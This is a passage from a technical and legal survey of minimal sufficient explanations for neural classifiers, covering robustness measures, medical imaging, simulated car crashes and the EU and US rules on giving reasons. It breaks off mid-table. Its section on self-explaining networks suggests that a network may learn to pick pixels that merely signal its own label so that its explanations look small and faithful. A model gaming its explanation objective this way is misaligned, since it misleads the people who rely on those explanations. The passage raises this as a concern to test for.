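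The disadvantage is that adding a feature can now make an explanation worse. In the earlier three-part picture, P, Q and R contribute +10, −12 and +12 to a score that must reach 1. Suppose that each part outside the explanation is visible half the time. P alone keeps the label in three of the four cases, so its β is 3/4. If we add Q, the label depends on whether R is visible, and β falls to 1/2. This happens because Q counts against the label, and adding it to the explanation makes it visible all the time instead of half the time.

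This can make a program that deletes features one at a time stop too early. As on a masked background, it may stop at three features because no pair of them is enough, even though one of the three would be enough alone. A reader might then wrongly conclude that the network needs all three.

*Unifying Formal Explanations*, by Bassan, Huang and Katz, describes how much harder this makes the search. Decision trees, which classify an input through a series of simple tests, are among the easiest classifiers to understand. A program can find a minimal explanation of a decision tree's output in polynomial time when β = 1, but Arenas and colleagues proved in 2022 that the problem is NP-hard for lower values of β. For neural networks, Bassan, Huang and Katz prove that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a set within a fixed multiple of the smallest size, even if the dataset contains only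 one background.

They also find that the difficulty largely disappears for global explanations, which average β over all inputs. Adding a feature never lowers this average. The average is the probability that two random inputs with the same values for the features in S also have the same class. This equals the sum of the squared class probabilities, averaged over the possible values of those features. Adding a feature splits each group of inputs that share these values into smaller groups. For each class, the average of the squared probabilities in the smaller groups is never less than the square of their average, which is the squared probability in the original group. In the three-part picture, adding Q to P raises the global average from 0.625 to 0.75, although it lowers β for the complete picture from 3/4 to 1/2.

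Deleting features one at a time is therefore enough to find a minimal global explanation, and it takes polynomial time for any classifier that runs quickly on a fixed dataset. But a global explanation identifies the features that determine the class for inputs in general, and some of them may have little to do with why a particular photograph got its label.

### Explanations that keep the confidence

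A confidence threshold is cheaper, because the program needs only a few extra conditions for when to stop. Kelly and Chockler use it in their search for complete explanations:

1. Rank the pixels by responsibility.
2. Move the pixels in that order from the original picture to a fully masked one, and run the network on both pictures after each move.
3. Stop when the masked picture has the original label with at least γ times the original confidence, and the original picture has lost that label. The pixels moved so far are the complete explanation, though it may not be exactly minimal.
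4. To match the original confidence, add further pixels, called adjustment pixels. If the confidence is too low, start with the highest-ranked of the remaining pixels, and if it is too high, start with the lowest-ranked. Stop when the two confidences agree to four decimal places.

This took about 6 seconds per image on ResNet50 and 16 seconds on Swin_t. ReX needed 53% of the image on average to match the original confidence, but the amount varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 28% of the image. Lowering γ from 1 to 0.5 made the complete explanations smaller, but they needed more adjustment pixels.

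A complete explanation also shows which label the network assigns when the pixels in it are removed. ResNet50 labelled one photograph "colobus monkey", but with those pixels removed it labelled the photograph "guenon", another kind of monkey. Kelly and Chockler conclude that the network used the pixels around the muzzle to tell the two species apart.

Matching the confidence exactly does not necessarily make an explanation more robust. For the washbasin, the adjustment pixels made the explanation larger and lowered the network's confidence in it.

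A high γ usually increases the margin over other classes, which should help when the background changes. But it does not guarantee that an explanation will hold on other backgrounds, because the program measures confidence only against the masked background. ConvAD's explanations met a threshold of γ = 0.9 and still failed on most photographs of other objects.

### Networks that explain themselves

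All these searches start with a finished network. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, instead train the network to output its own explanation, a method they call sufficient subset training. The network has an extra output for every feature, between 0 and 1, and the explanation consists of the features whose output is at least 0.5. Training minimises

L = L_pred + λL_faith + ξL_card.

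The three terms penalise wrong labels, labels that change when features outside the explanation take other values, and large explanations. The last term is the sum of the extra outputs, and the weights λ and ξ balance the three terms.

The replacement values determine what kind of robustness the network learns. They can be a fixed masking value, random values, or values from an attack that searches within a small range for changes that would flip the label. The table shows results for images and two language tasks, classifying film reviews as positive or negative (IMDB) and judging whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI). "Label kept" is the share of test inputs where the explanation passed the same kind of test.

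| Task | Other features | Average size | Label kept | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Attack | 1.4% | 99.3% | +0.15 |
| MNIST | Random values | 0.65% | 99.1% | +0.36 |
| MNIST | Zero | 23.7% | 96.5% | −1.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | Attack | 13.0% | 90.4% | −1.96 |
| ImageNet | Attack | 0.46% | 80.9% | −4.7 |
| IMDB | Masked words | 29.0% | 98.1% | −0.89 |
| IMDB | Random words | 49.7% | 95.7% | −0.87 |
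| SNLI | Masked words | 39.0% | 95.9% | −0.32 |
| SNLI | Random words | 53.7% | 95.4% | −0.61 |

The main advantage is speed. Explaining an ImageNet picture took about a ten-thousandth of a second, while the other tools tested took two to four and a half minutes. On SNLI, two of those tools, Anchors and SIS, gave much smaller explanations, with 10% to 13% of the words, but these kept the label less than half the time.

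In the language results, explanations that had to work with random words were larger than those that had to work with masked ones, which is the expected effect of requiring robustness. The image results are harder to interpret. The attack could change each pixel by at most 0.12, so most of the picture's information still reached the network. As with a small ε in the five-feature example, very few features may then need to stay fixed. The 0.46% for ImageNet is therefore not comparable with ReX's 3%, because the pixels in a ReX explanation have to produce the label when everything else is blank.

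For random values on MNIST, an explanation of 0.65% is about five pixels, which is too few to show a digit. The same network chooses the pixels and then classifies them, so it may have learned to choose pixels that signal the label it has already computed. Training would reward this, because the explanation would be small and the label would stay the same. One could check by training a second network only on ordinary digits and testing whether it can classify the same fragments.

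The method also has practical drawbacks. Training takes at least twice as much computation, and more when it includes attacks. Developers must tune the balance between the aims. The ImageNet network lost 4.7 points of accuracy. When the weight on size is close to zero, explanations include half the input. Bassan, Eliav and Gur think this happens because the explanation outputs hardly change from their random starting values, about half of which are above the threshold of 0.5. None of the networks guarantees that a particular explanation is robust. On ImageNet, about one explanation in five failed under attack, and those that passed could still fail under a change the attack did not find.

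### How much robustness is enough?

An explanation that isn't robust enough may work only against one background. In the ladybug example, the classification changed to "newt" when a few more pixels became visible. But requiring too much robustness makes the explanation include most of the input, so it is no longer very informative.

In the classifier with 100 features, an explanation that holds for 99% of random settings of the other features uses 29 features, and making it hold for every setting adds 26 more. The smaller explanation fails only if at least 46 of the other 71 features are −1. This rarely happens by chance, but someone who could choose the values could easily cause it, and it might be common if the features tended to change together. The stricter guarantee is worth the extra features when an opponent controls the rest of the input, or when nobody knows how the other features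 will vary. If the backgrounds are predictable, a high β on a realistic sample gives most of the protection with about half as many features.

For photographs, requiring the label to hold for every value of the other pixels may be the wrong goal, because a good classifier should change its answer when a large, clear dog surrounds a few ladybug pixels. Only a set of pixels that leaves no room for a more prominent object could meet the requirement. A worse classifier, which labelled the picture "ladybug" whatever else appeared in it, would have smaller abductive explanations.

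Researchers who study the internal parts of language models face a similar choice. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a small language model into about 10,000 active components, of which an average of 205 matter at each position in a text. They require the important components to reproduce the model's output with any combination of the others present, and they train against an adversary that looks for combinations that disrupt it. Removing all the unimportant components together would be a weaker test, because two components that each affect the output might cancel each other out. The result withstands a short search fairly well, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model's output of 0.83 after 20 steps, but the divergence reaches 25 after 160 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues add that complete robustness would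 not necessarily be desirable.

No single level of robustness suits every use, so it helps to report how the size of an explanation changes as the requirement gets stricter, for example by giving the size needed for a β of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 on a named set of backgrounds. If the size hardly changes, a small part of the picture is enough on those backgrounds. If β stays low until the explanation includes most of the picture, the network's evidence is spread out or easily outweighed, and no search method will find a small explanation that is robust on those backgrounds.

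## What can an explanation show in medicine and safety testing?

How robust an explanation must be depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. Suppose a classifier labels a brain scan "tumour", and ReX reports a small patch of pixels as the explanation. A doctor who sees the patch might draw any of four conclusions, and they need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
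| The patch was enough once | One run of the classifier with everything else masked |
| The patch is enough in all the cases that matter | Runs on a realistic sample of backgrounds, or a proof that covers every background |
| The classifier used the patch on this scan | Changes to the patch in the complete scan, and a search for other sufficient patches |
| The label is correct | An independent diagnosis, such as a biopsy |

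ReX establishes the first claim, but only for one masking value. Assessing the second requires β or, for the strictest version of the claim, an abductive explanation. Even an abductive explanation would not establish the third claim, because more than one set can be sufficient, as ABC and ABDE both are in the five-feature classifier. A better test of the third claim is to mask the patch in the complete scan. If the label changes, it depended on the patch, but if it stays the same, the patch may still have contributed, because another part of the scan may be enough to replace it.

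The fourth claim is about the patient. A classifier can rely on the right part of a scan and still misclassify a harmless cyst as a tumour, and no experiment on the classifier alone can rule out such an error.

### Matching a radiologist's outline

A common check in medical imaging is to compare an explanation with the region that a doctor marks. Blake, Chockler and colleagues (2023), in *MRxaI*, did this for a ResNet50 classifier that detects gliomas, a type of brain tumour. The data were 3,929 MRI slices from 110 patients. A radiologist had found tumour in 1,370 of the slices, and the classifier missed it in 118 of those. The researchers explained the other 1,252 with five tools and measured the overlap with the radiologist's outline:

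| Tool | Average Dice score | Average number of separate areas |
|---|---|---|
| ReX | 0.42 | 1.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.33 | 9.1 |
| SHAP | 0.27 | 12.0 |
| LIME | 0.16 | 2.4 |
| RISE | 0.10 | 2.6 |

Each of the five tools marked pixels that were enough for the label "tumour", so all five passed the test for the first claim. But they marked very different parts of the head.

Overlap is an awkward measure for minimal explanations, because a small set of pixels gets a low Dice score even if it lies entirely inside the tumour. Using overlap also assumes that the classifier relies on the same regions a radiologist would. Grad-CAM often marked areas around the skull, perhaps because the skull's sharp edges resemble those of a tumour. If the classifier does respond to those edges, an accurate explanation should include them, which would lower its score. Blake, Kelly and colleagues concluded in *Explainable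 AI for the Classification of Brain MRIs* (2024) that all the tools they evaluated had limitations on this kind of task, though ReX did better than the other tools that need no access to the network's internals.

### Spectra with a planted answer

Researchers can get around this problem by creating data in which they know which features matter. *SpecReX* (Blake, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) adapts ReX to Raman spectroscopy, which shines a laser on a sample and measures how its molecules change the energy of the light. The result is a graph whose peaks reflect the sample's chemistry. To hide part of the graph, SpecReX replaces it with a line between its two ends and adds a little noise, because setting it to zero would look like a detector fault.

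The team simulated three datasets, with 10,000 training spectra per class. In the simplest, one fixed peak identified each class and a second peak appeared at random. In the second, each class had two identifying peaks, and the classifier needed both. In the most complex, each class had 18 features, only one of which mattered.

Blake and colleagues show examples in which SpecReX marked the planted peaks. They also counted the peaks each tool reported. On the simplest dataset, SpecReX averaged about two, while three versions of SHAP averaged around 280. On the most complex, SpecReX averaged 1.1 for one class and 10.7 for the other, while SHAP averaged roughly 580 to 600. SpecReX was less precise when two peaks mattered, averaging 22.6 for one of the classes.

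These results are encouraging, but a planted answer shows what a classifier should have learned, not necessarily what it did learn. The classifiers for the simplest and most complex datasets were only about 83% accurate, so they may have relied partly on something else. Blake and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell a classifier's mistake from an explanation tool's mistake. They had not yet used patient samples and planned to test laboratory-made mixtures before tissue from cancer studies.

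### The stroke explanation that moved

With real scans, the choice of masking value can determine which part of the body an explanation highlights. In *3D ReX*, Navaratnarajah, Martin and colleagues (2025) trained a network on three-dimensional brain scans from 1,236 people, 655 of whom had had a stroke. The network was 97% accurate on 124 held-out scans. They then searched for explanations using three kinds of replacement for the hidden regions. Replacing them with zero produced explanations close to the damaged tissue, while using patches from a healthy person's scan produced explanations in a different part of the brain. Using the average brightness of the stroke scans produced nothing the researchers could interpret.

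Healthy patches are more like real brain tissue than zeros are, so their explanations may be more informative, even though they look wrong and the explanations from zero look right. Navaratnarajah and colleagues suggest that the network relies on a complex set of regions and that the unexpected ones might even reveal new biology. Another possibility is that the network learned differences between scanners or image processing, because the stroke scans came from one collection and the healthy scans from another. The team aligned all the scans to one template to reduce such differences, but this would not remove all of them. Testing the network on stroke and healthy scans from the same hospital would help to show whether it relies on them.

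### Turning a healthy scan into a diseased one

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, use explanations as raw material for a different question. When a classifier labels a scan healthy, what small change would make it say "tumour"? Their program works as follows:

1. It finds the most similar scan, in a reference set, that the classifier labels "tumour".
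2. It takes the pixel values from that scan's explanation, which ReX has computed in advance.
3. It places a small rectangle on the healthy scan, either at the centre of that explanation or where a doctor chooses.
4. It moves each pixel in the rectangle one step towards the nearest of those values and runs the classifier.
5. If the label stays the same, it takes larger steps and then tries larger rectangles. It gives up on a rectangle when the scan has changed too much.
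6. Once the label changes, it smooths the edges of the altered area.

The test images were 560 brain slices and 277 photographs of skin lesions, all of which the classifiers had labelled negative, rightly or wrongly. An attempt succeeded only if the label changed and the new image stayed within a set distance of the original. The best version, which used complete explanations, succeeded on 85% of the brain slices at a distance of 0.25 and 67% of the skin photographs at a distance of 0.48. These distances are on LPIPS, a scale designed to match how different two images look to people.

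Two rival methods used generative networks to redraw the image. They usually changed much more of it, and on the skin photographs they succeeded more often when the distance limit was loose enough. Kelly and colleagues object that such methods explain one black box with another, so nobody can tell which network is responsible for a change. A similar worry applies to *Med-CAM* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2026), which trains a separate network to draw minimal maps of the evidence for a diagnosis, although anyone can check such a map by running the classifier on the marked pixels.

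The altered scans show changes that would alter the classifier's label, and are not meant to show what a disease would look like. If a faint smudge that no doctor would call a tumour is enough to change the label, the method has found a fault in the classifier. In one example, the classifier had missed a real tumour, and the altered scan shows a small change that would have switched the label to "tumour". The results depend on the variety of scans in the reference set, and the team has not yet tested whether doctors find the images useful.

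### Why "no tumour" is hard to explain

A sufficient explanation of the output "tumour" can highlight the tumour in the image, but an explanation of "no tumour" has no such region to highlight. If the classifier also outputs "no tumour" for a blank image, the explanation is the empty set, which is useless to a doctor.

Chockler and Halpern argue that the definition of a partial explanation can handle such cases if we choose the contexts and probabilities carefully. The main difficulty is that tumours are rare. Fewer than 1% of people develop a brain tumour in their lifetime, so a classifier will output "no tumour" for nearly every scan, whichever pixel we hold fixed. A single dark pixel therefore has a β close to 1. Its α can also be high, because it belongs to some minimal set of changes that would make a tumour appear. These scores make one pixel an excellent explanation, which is absurd.

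An example with invented numbers shows how their remedies work. Suppose a tumour can appear at any of three sites, but never at two at once, and the scan being explained is clear at all three. In the general population, the classifier finds a tumour in one scan in 1,000. Among patients whose doctors suspect a tumour, it finds one at site 1 in 15% of scans, at site 2 in 10% and at site 3 in 5%. Tumours are split among the sites in the same proportions in both groups. Holding a whole site at its clear values removes any tumour there, but holding a single pixel does not.

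| Pixels held at their clear values | β, general population | β, suspected patients |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel at site 1 | 0.999 | 0.70 |
| All of site 1 | 0.9995 | 0.85 |
| Sites 1 and 2 | 0.9998 | 0.95 |
| All three sites | 1 | 1 |

Chockler and Halpern first replace the general population with patients with a suspected tumour, which lowers the single pixel's β from 0.999 to 0.70. They then require α and β to be very close to 1, so the explanation must cover all the likely sites. Lowering the required β to 0.85 would instead focus the explanation on the most suspicious region, because site 1 would then be enough.

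They also suggest restricting the set of contexts, K, to scans in which every unsuspicious region has a neutral colour. If only site 1 is suspicious, holding it clear then gives a β of 1. A radiologist does something similar when pointing to a doubtful area and explaining why it isn't a tumour. But the restriction assumes that the other areas are clear. If the classifier has missed a tumour at site 3, an explanation limited to site 1 can still have a perfect score.

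Knowledge of tumours can make the explanation smaller. If every tumour that the classifier can detect exceeds a certain size, a fine enough grid of pixels that could not belong to a tumour rules one out. Suppose the smallest detectable tumour fills a square 16 pixels wide. In a scan of 256 by 256 pixels, these grid pixels can be 16 pixels apart in each direction, because any such square must still contain one of them. The grid then has 256 pixels, about 0.4% of the scan. This argument depends on the assumption about size, and a classifier might also respond to smaller or stranger patterns.

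The usual search methods can't produce explanations like these because they start by ranking the pixels, and a "no tumour" label gives no obvious ranking when a tumour could appear almost anywhere in the brain. *Explaining Negative Classifications of AI Models in Tumor Diagnosis* (Kelly, Chockler and Blake, 2025) introduces nito, a tool that computes a template in advance from the classifier and a dataset, then lays it over each new scan. This is quick and works with proprietary classifiers. But the template doesn't depend on the patient's scan, so the choice of pixels reflects how the classifier detects tumours in general more than anything particular to that patient.

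### Do explanations improve doctors' decisions?

The developers of these causal tools have not yet measured how the tools affect doctors' decisions, but other researchers have tested other kinds of explanation. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, covers 13 studies that measured performance. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two.

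One of the more favourable results comes from *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, a study of 76 dermatologists. Their average balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to finding melanomas and recognising harmless lesions, was 79.9% with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations added. With the explanations, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same. Some of these individual changes are probably due to chance, but the study gives no reason to expect that every doctor will benefit.

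Heat maps, which are closer to the explanations in this field, helped less. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its predictions and 88.5% when a heat map was added, but the last increase was not statistically significant. In another experiment in the review, 118 people without medical expertise reported better understanding, more trust and greater satisfaction with counterfactual images than with two other kinds of explanation. Satisfaction ratings are a poor substitute for measured accuracy, though, because people may like an explanation that misleads them.

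How doctors respond when the AI is wrong matters most. Ideally, an explanation would lower their trust in wrong advice and raise it in right advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, another scoping review, cites a study that deliberately mixed correct and incorrect recommendations. In that study, explanations helped clinicians accept the correct ones and reject the incorrect ones. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* found hints of the same effect in the diagnosis of genetic syndromes. When the AI was wrong, participants' average confidence fell by 0.154 with explanations and by 0.056 without them. The uncertainty was large, and some wrong predictions still misled people.

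*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* describes the opposite effect, the "white box paradox", in which a persuasive explanation of wrong advice builds undeserved trust in the system. Minimal explanations seem vulnerable to this because a wrong label has a sufficient set of pixels, just as a right one does. If the set for a wrong label lies in a plausible part of the scan, it will look like good evidence.

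A useful control is to give doctors deliberately false explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes such a test for a system that recommends insulin doses. In ten cases, the researchers shuffled the reasons attached to each recommendation without telling the doctors. If doctors' decisions improve just as much with shuffled reasons as with real ones, the content of the explanation can't have caused the improvement. Researchers could easily run the same test with ReX by moving its patch to another part of the scan.

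### Reproducing a crash

In safety testing, the outcome is often easier to check than a diagnosis, because a simulator shows whether a car crashed. In *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) apply the masked-picture definition to a simulated car that a neural network steers around obstacles. Each obstacle corresponds to a pixel, and removing it from the track corresponds to masking. An explanation is a minimal set of obstacles that reproduces the crash on an otherwise empty track.

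A drive takes time, unlike a single classification, so the researchers had to adjust the definition. They keep the shape of the track fixed because the car needs a track to drive on. An explanation can include only obstacles that the car's sensor detected, since an obstacle beyond the crash site cannot have caused the crash. It must also reproduce the same type of crash, for example into the same obstacle. Otherwise, a set of obstacles could pass the test by causing an unrelated accident further along the track.

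The explanations covered 32 crashes on tracks with 6, 9, 12 or 15 obstacles. The median explanation had between two and three obstacles, even on the most crowded tracks. With so few obstacles, an exhaustive search is possible, but at 15 obstacles it took a median of 1,152 simulated drives. A search guided by responsibility scores needed 399 and found explanations of the same median size.

These explanations do not show how to prevent the crash. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash, so an engineer might remove obstacle 3. The car would still crash, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also enough. Removing both 1 and 3 prevents this crash, which makes them a necessary explanation, although they could not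 cause the crash by themselves.

The team used necessary explanations to look for small changes to a scene that would avoid the crash. They tested 15 track designs in two simulators, with 100 crashes for each design and up to 400 drives per crash. In the simpler simulator, necessary explanations and a random search over changes to the obstacles both always succeeded, but necessary explanations changed the scene less. On one short, narrow track with 15 obstacles, the average change was 0.25 with necessary explanations, 0.38 with an earlier method called DeCaF and 0.58 with random search. In the more realistic simulator, no method always succeeded, but necessary explanations had the highest success rate.

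Even a necessary explanation is specific to one type of crash. Under the definition, hitting a different obstacle is a changed outcome, so engineers still need to check that the car reaches the end of the track.

### Why a reproduced crash can't certify a car

One crash is enough to show that a car can crash. In these simulations, the same scene always leads to the same drive, so a minimal set of obstacles that causes a crash is a repeatable demonstration of a fault. It is also easier to study than the original scene because it leaves out the obstacles that the crash did not require.

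Yaacov and colleagues add that engineers can generate more crashes by keeping the minimal set and varying everything else. This isn't guaranteed to work, because the definition only requires the set to cause a crash on an otherwise empty track. An extra obstacle might make the car turn earlier and miss the ones in the set, just as a few extra pixels changed the classifier's output from ladybug to newt. But the method can be useful even if it often fails. Suppose that the car crashes on one random track in 10,000, and that a minimal set causes the same crash on 20% of tracks when the other obstacles vary. Engineers who keep the set will then see a new crash about once every five drives. That is 2,000 times the rate on random tracks, even though a β of 0.2 would be poor for an explanation meant to hold in general.

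Certification needs a claim about every scene the car may meet. Explaining 32 crashes, or removing their causes, does not show whether there are others that nobody has found. The explained crashes also cannot be used to estimate how common crashes are, because they came from a program that searches for failures. To be 95% confident that the car crashes on fewer than one track in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 consecutive successes on tracks drawn at random from realistic conditions, and to show that it never crashes, they would need a proof.

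If a patch of skull is enough for a classifier to label a scan "tumour", the classifier has a weakness that its developers should investigate. If the patch lies inside a real tumour, the developers learn that the classifier can detect that tumour, but not whether it will detect others.

### Should post-hoc explanations justify decisions?

A post-hoc explanation is produced by a separate tool after a model has given its output. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people making high-stakes decisions should use models that are understandable in themselves instead of relying on such explanations. Rudin reasoned that if an explanation matched everything a black-box model computes, it would be the whole model, and nobody would need the black box. An explanation simple enough to read must therefore be wrong about the model in some cases, and the user can't tell which. Rudin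 also disputed the common belief that understandable models must be less accurate, at least for data with meaningful features such as age or number of previous arrests.

In 2021 Ghassemi and colleagues argued that a heat map may show that part of a chest X-ray affected a classifier's output without showing what about that part mattered. The doctor then guesses, usually in the classifier's favor. They recommended thorough testing on varied groups of patients as a more direct reason for trust. Blake and colleagues, who build explanation tools themselves, cite this work's warning that people may use explanations to confirm what they already believe and become less vigilant.

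Rudin's argument applies less directly to minimal sufficient sets than to tools such as LIME, which fit a simpler model that can disagree with the original. ReX runs the actual classifier on the image's pixels, so its narrow claim that the selected pixels were enough to produce the label on the background used is true. But a doctor deciding on surgery needs to know whether the label is correct, and the claim gives little help with that, so Rudin's objection still applies in a different form. Ghassemi and colleagues' point applies in full, since a patch of pixels does not show whether its brightness, texture or outline produced the label.

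Recent work has repeated the warning, but researchers are still looking for better explanations. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a broad review, states that an explanation must be accurate and that most methods make a system seem more interpretable than it is. It recommends telling doctors about a system's intended use, limits and uncertainty so they can decide when to trust it, check it or reject it.

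The main reply is that explanations are for finding faults. *Using actual causality for debugging and explainability* (Chockler, 2026) presents explanation as a debugging technique, in contrast to the traditional view that explanations exist to suit human readers. A debugging tool only has to find problems often enough to be worth running, and does not have to justify any single decision. Developers can confirm each problem with further tests.

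*Explainable AI for Computational Pathology Identifies Model Limitations and Tissue Biomarkers* introduces HIPPO, a post-hoc method that adds or removes patches of tissue in microscope images and records how a model's prediction changes. Tests on models trained to detect the spread of breast cancer showed that the models may overlook small tumours and that healthy tissue can mislead them. They also showed that attention maps, a popular kind of post-hoc heat map, often highlight regions that do not directly affect the prediction.

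This reply gives the critics much of what they wanted. Ghassemi and colleagues also accepted that explanations can help developers check a model, and objected to using them to justify decisions about individual patients. The two sides still disagree about what hospitals should use in the meantime. Blake and colleagues write that models that perform better are typically less interpretable, which Rudin disputes. With tabular data, such as 20 facts about each loan applicant, a hospital or bank can train both an interpretable model and a black box and compare them. The comparison is harder for scans because individual pixels mean little to a person, so an interpretable model needs some way to turn them into concepts.

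Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is There a Tumor?*, propose models that justify their own findings by linking clinical concepts to specific places in the scan. This is closer to what Rudin recommends, and to how a radiologist would defend a diagnosis. But a network that labels a tumour "irregular border" may have detected it in some other way. To find out, researchers would have to smooth the border in the scan and see whether the diagnosis changes.

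## Can a partial explanation satisfy a legal duty to give reasons?

Laws in the European Union and the United States require some organisations to explain decisions that a computer system made or influenced, such as refusing someone credit. A partial explanation can meet part of this requirement, but rarely all of it. It identifies facts that were enough for the decision in a measured share of cases, whereas the laws require the main reasons or an account of how the system reached its result. None of the rules below specifies how large that share must be, or whether running the same tool again must give the same reason.

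| Rule | In force in December 2026? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Yes | An account of the procedure and principles actually applied |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Since August 2026, but it relies on a classification that starts in December 2027 | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| US Regulation B | Yes | A list of the principal reasons for refusing credit |
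| US Federal Rule of Evidence 707 | No, only a proposal | Proof that machine-generated evidence is reliable |

### The European right to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may still make them if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person consents. Article 15 then entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The preamble mentions an explanation of an individual decision but the articles do not, so lawyers disagreed for years about whether people had a right to one.

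The EU's highest court settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she could not afford it. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score that showed very good credit. This was apparently not the result that led to the refusal.

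The CJEU held that people have a genuine right to an explanation of both the mechanism and its result. Even if the system is complex, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets the person understand which of their data it used. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible.

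A minimal sufficient explanation meets only part of this standard. It names some of the data but leaves out any the system used but didn't need, as AB does in the five-feature classifier. It also doesn't show how the system combined the data.

The CJEU wrote that, for profiling of this kind, a national court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have led to a different result. Such an explanation is closer to a counterfactual.

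The Austrian court also asked whether the customer must be able to check that the decision was based on the information she received. Its expert wanted the company to disclose her data, the formula, the value it gave her for each factor and the ranges of data that receive the same value. To make checking possible, the expert also wanted a list of the scores that the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers. The CJEU did not require such a list, but it ruled that a company can't refuse to explain just by citing a trade secret. The company must give the protected information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

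The duty also applies to credit agencies that leave the final decision to someone else. In a 2023 case about the German agency SCHUFA, the CJEU held that a score counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it (summarised in Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*). The EU's proposed changes to the GDPR were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

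### Article 86 and its missing start date

The EU's AI Act adds a second right, which covers decisions people make with the help of an AI system as well as fully automated ones. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, anyone who believes that such a decision has significantly harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation. The explanation must cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to the "high-risk" systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. ComplianceHub's *EU AI Act August 2 2026* lists credit scoring as a high-risk use.

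It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed several parts of the AI Act but not Article 86. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the provisions not postponed apply from 2 August 2026. But the regulation postponed to 2 December 2027 the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk. Until then, a bank can argue that no system legally counts as high-risk and that Article 86 has nothing to apply to.

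When a high-risk system is already in use before the classification rules apply, the amended Act covers it only if its design later changes significantly. Read literally, a bank could install a scoring system in November 2027, leave its design alone and never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

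The practical loss may be small, because Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. An essay published by AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 will remain secondary to the GDPR for this reason. The European consumer organisation BEUC expects more from it, and its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively.

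The phrase "main elements of the decision" suggests a list of important factors. It could cover a minimal sufficient set, but the article doesn't define the phrase or require the elements to be sufficient or necessary.

### The American duty to name the principal reasons

US law has required lenders to explain refusals since the 1970s. When Congress extended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976, it expected applicants to benefit from learning, for example, that they had moved or changed jobs too recently, as Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* recounts. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires a specific statement of the principal reasons, according to the text quoted in a post in BankersOnline's *Reg B adverse action*. A lender cannot tell applicants only that their score was too low.

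*Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, says that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender must not leave out any principal reason, although more than four are unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted. For example, "length of residence" is an acceptable reason even if the lender doesn't say whether the residence was too short. Regulation B therefore requires a list of main factors, but the list need not be a sufficient set or tell the applicant what would have changed the decision.

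The guidance on how the duty to give reasons applies to AI has changed repeatedly. In 2022 the CFPB warned that lenders may not use complex algorithms if doing so prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons (ABA Banking Journal, 2022). In a second circular, it warned lenders that use AI not to rely on the checklist in its sample forms (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials*, 2023). The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with many other documents. The first is listed in the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* (2025), and the second in Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025).

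The withdrawal did not change Regulation B. Later amendments took effect on 21 July 2026, but none of the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concerns the statement of reasons. The CFPB may have returned to its earlier position. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, a column in a mortgage trade magazine, reports that it issued a new circular on 5 May 2026 that closely resembles the one from 2022. Lenders owe applicants specific and accurate reasons even if Liput is wrong about the circular.

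### A refusal with two sufficient reasons

Suppose a lender gives points for four facts and approves anyone who scores at least 85. Maya has missed a payment, has high debts, has been in her job for years and has recently moved.

| Fact | Points if favourable | Points if unfavourable | Maya's points |
|---|---|---|---|
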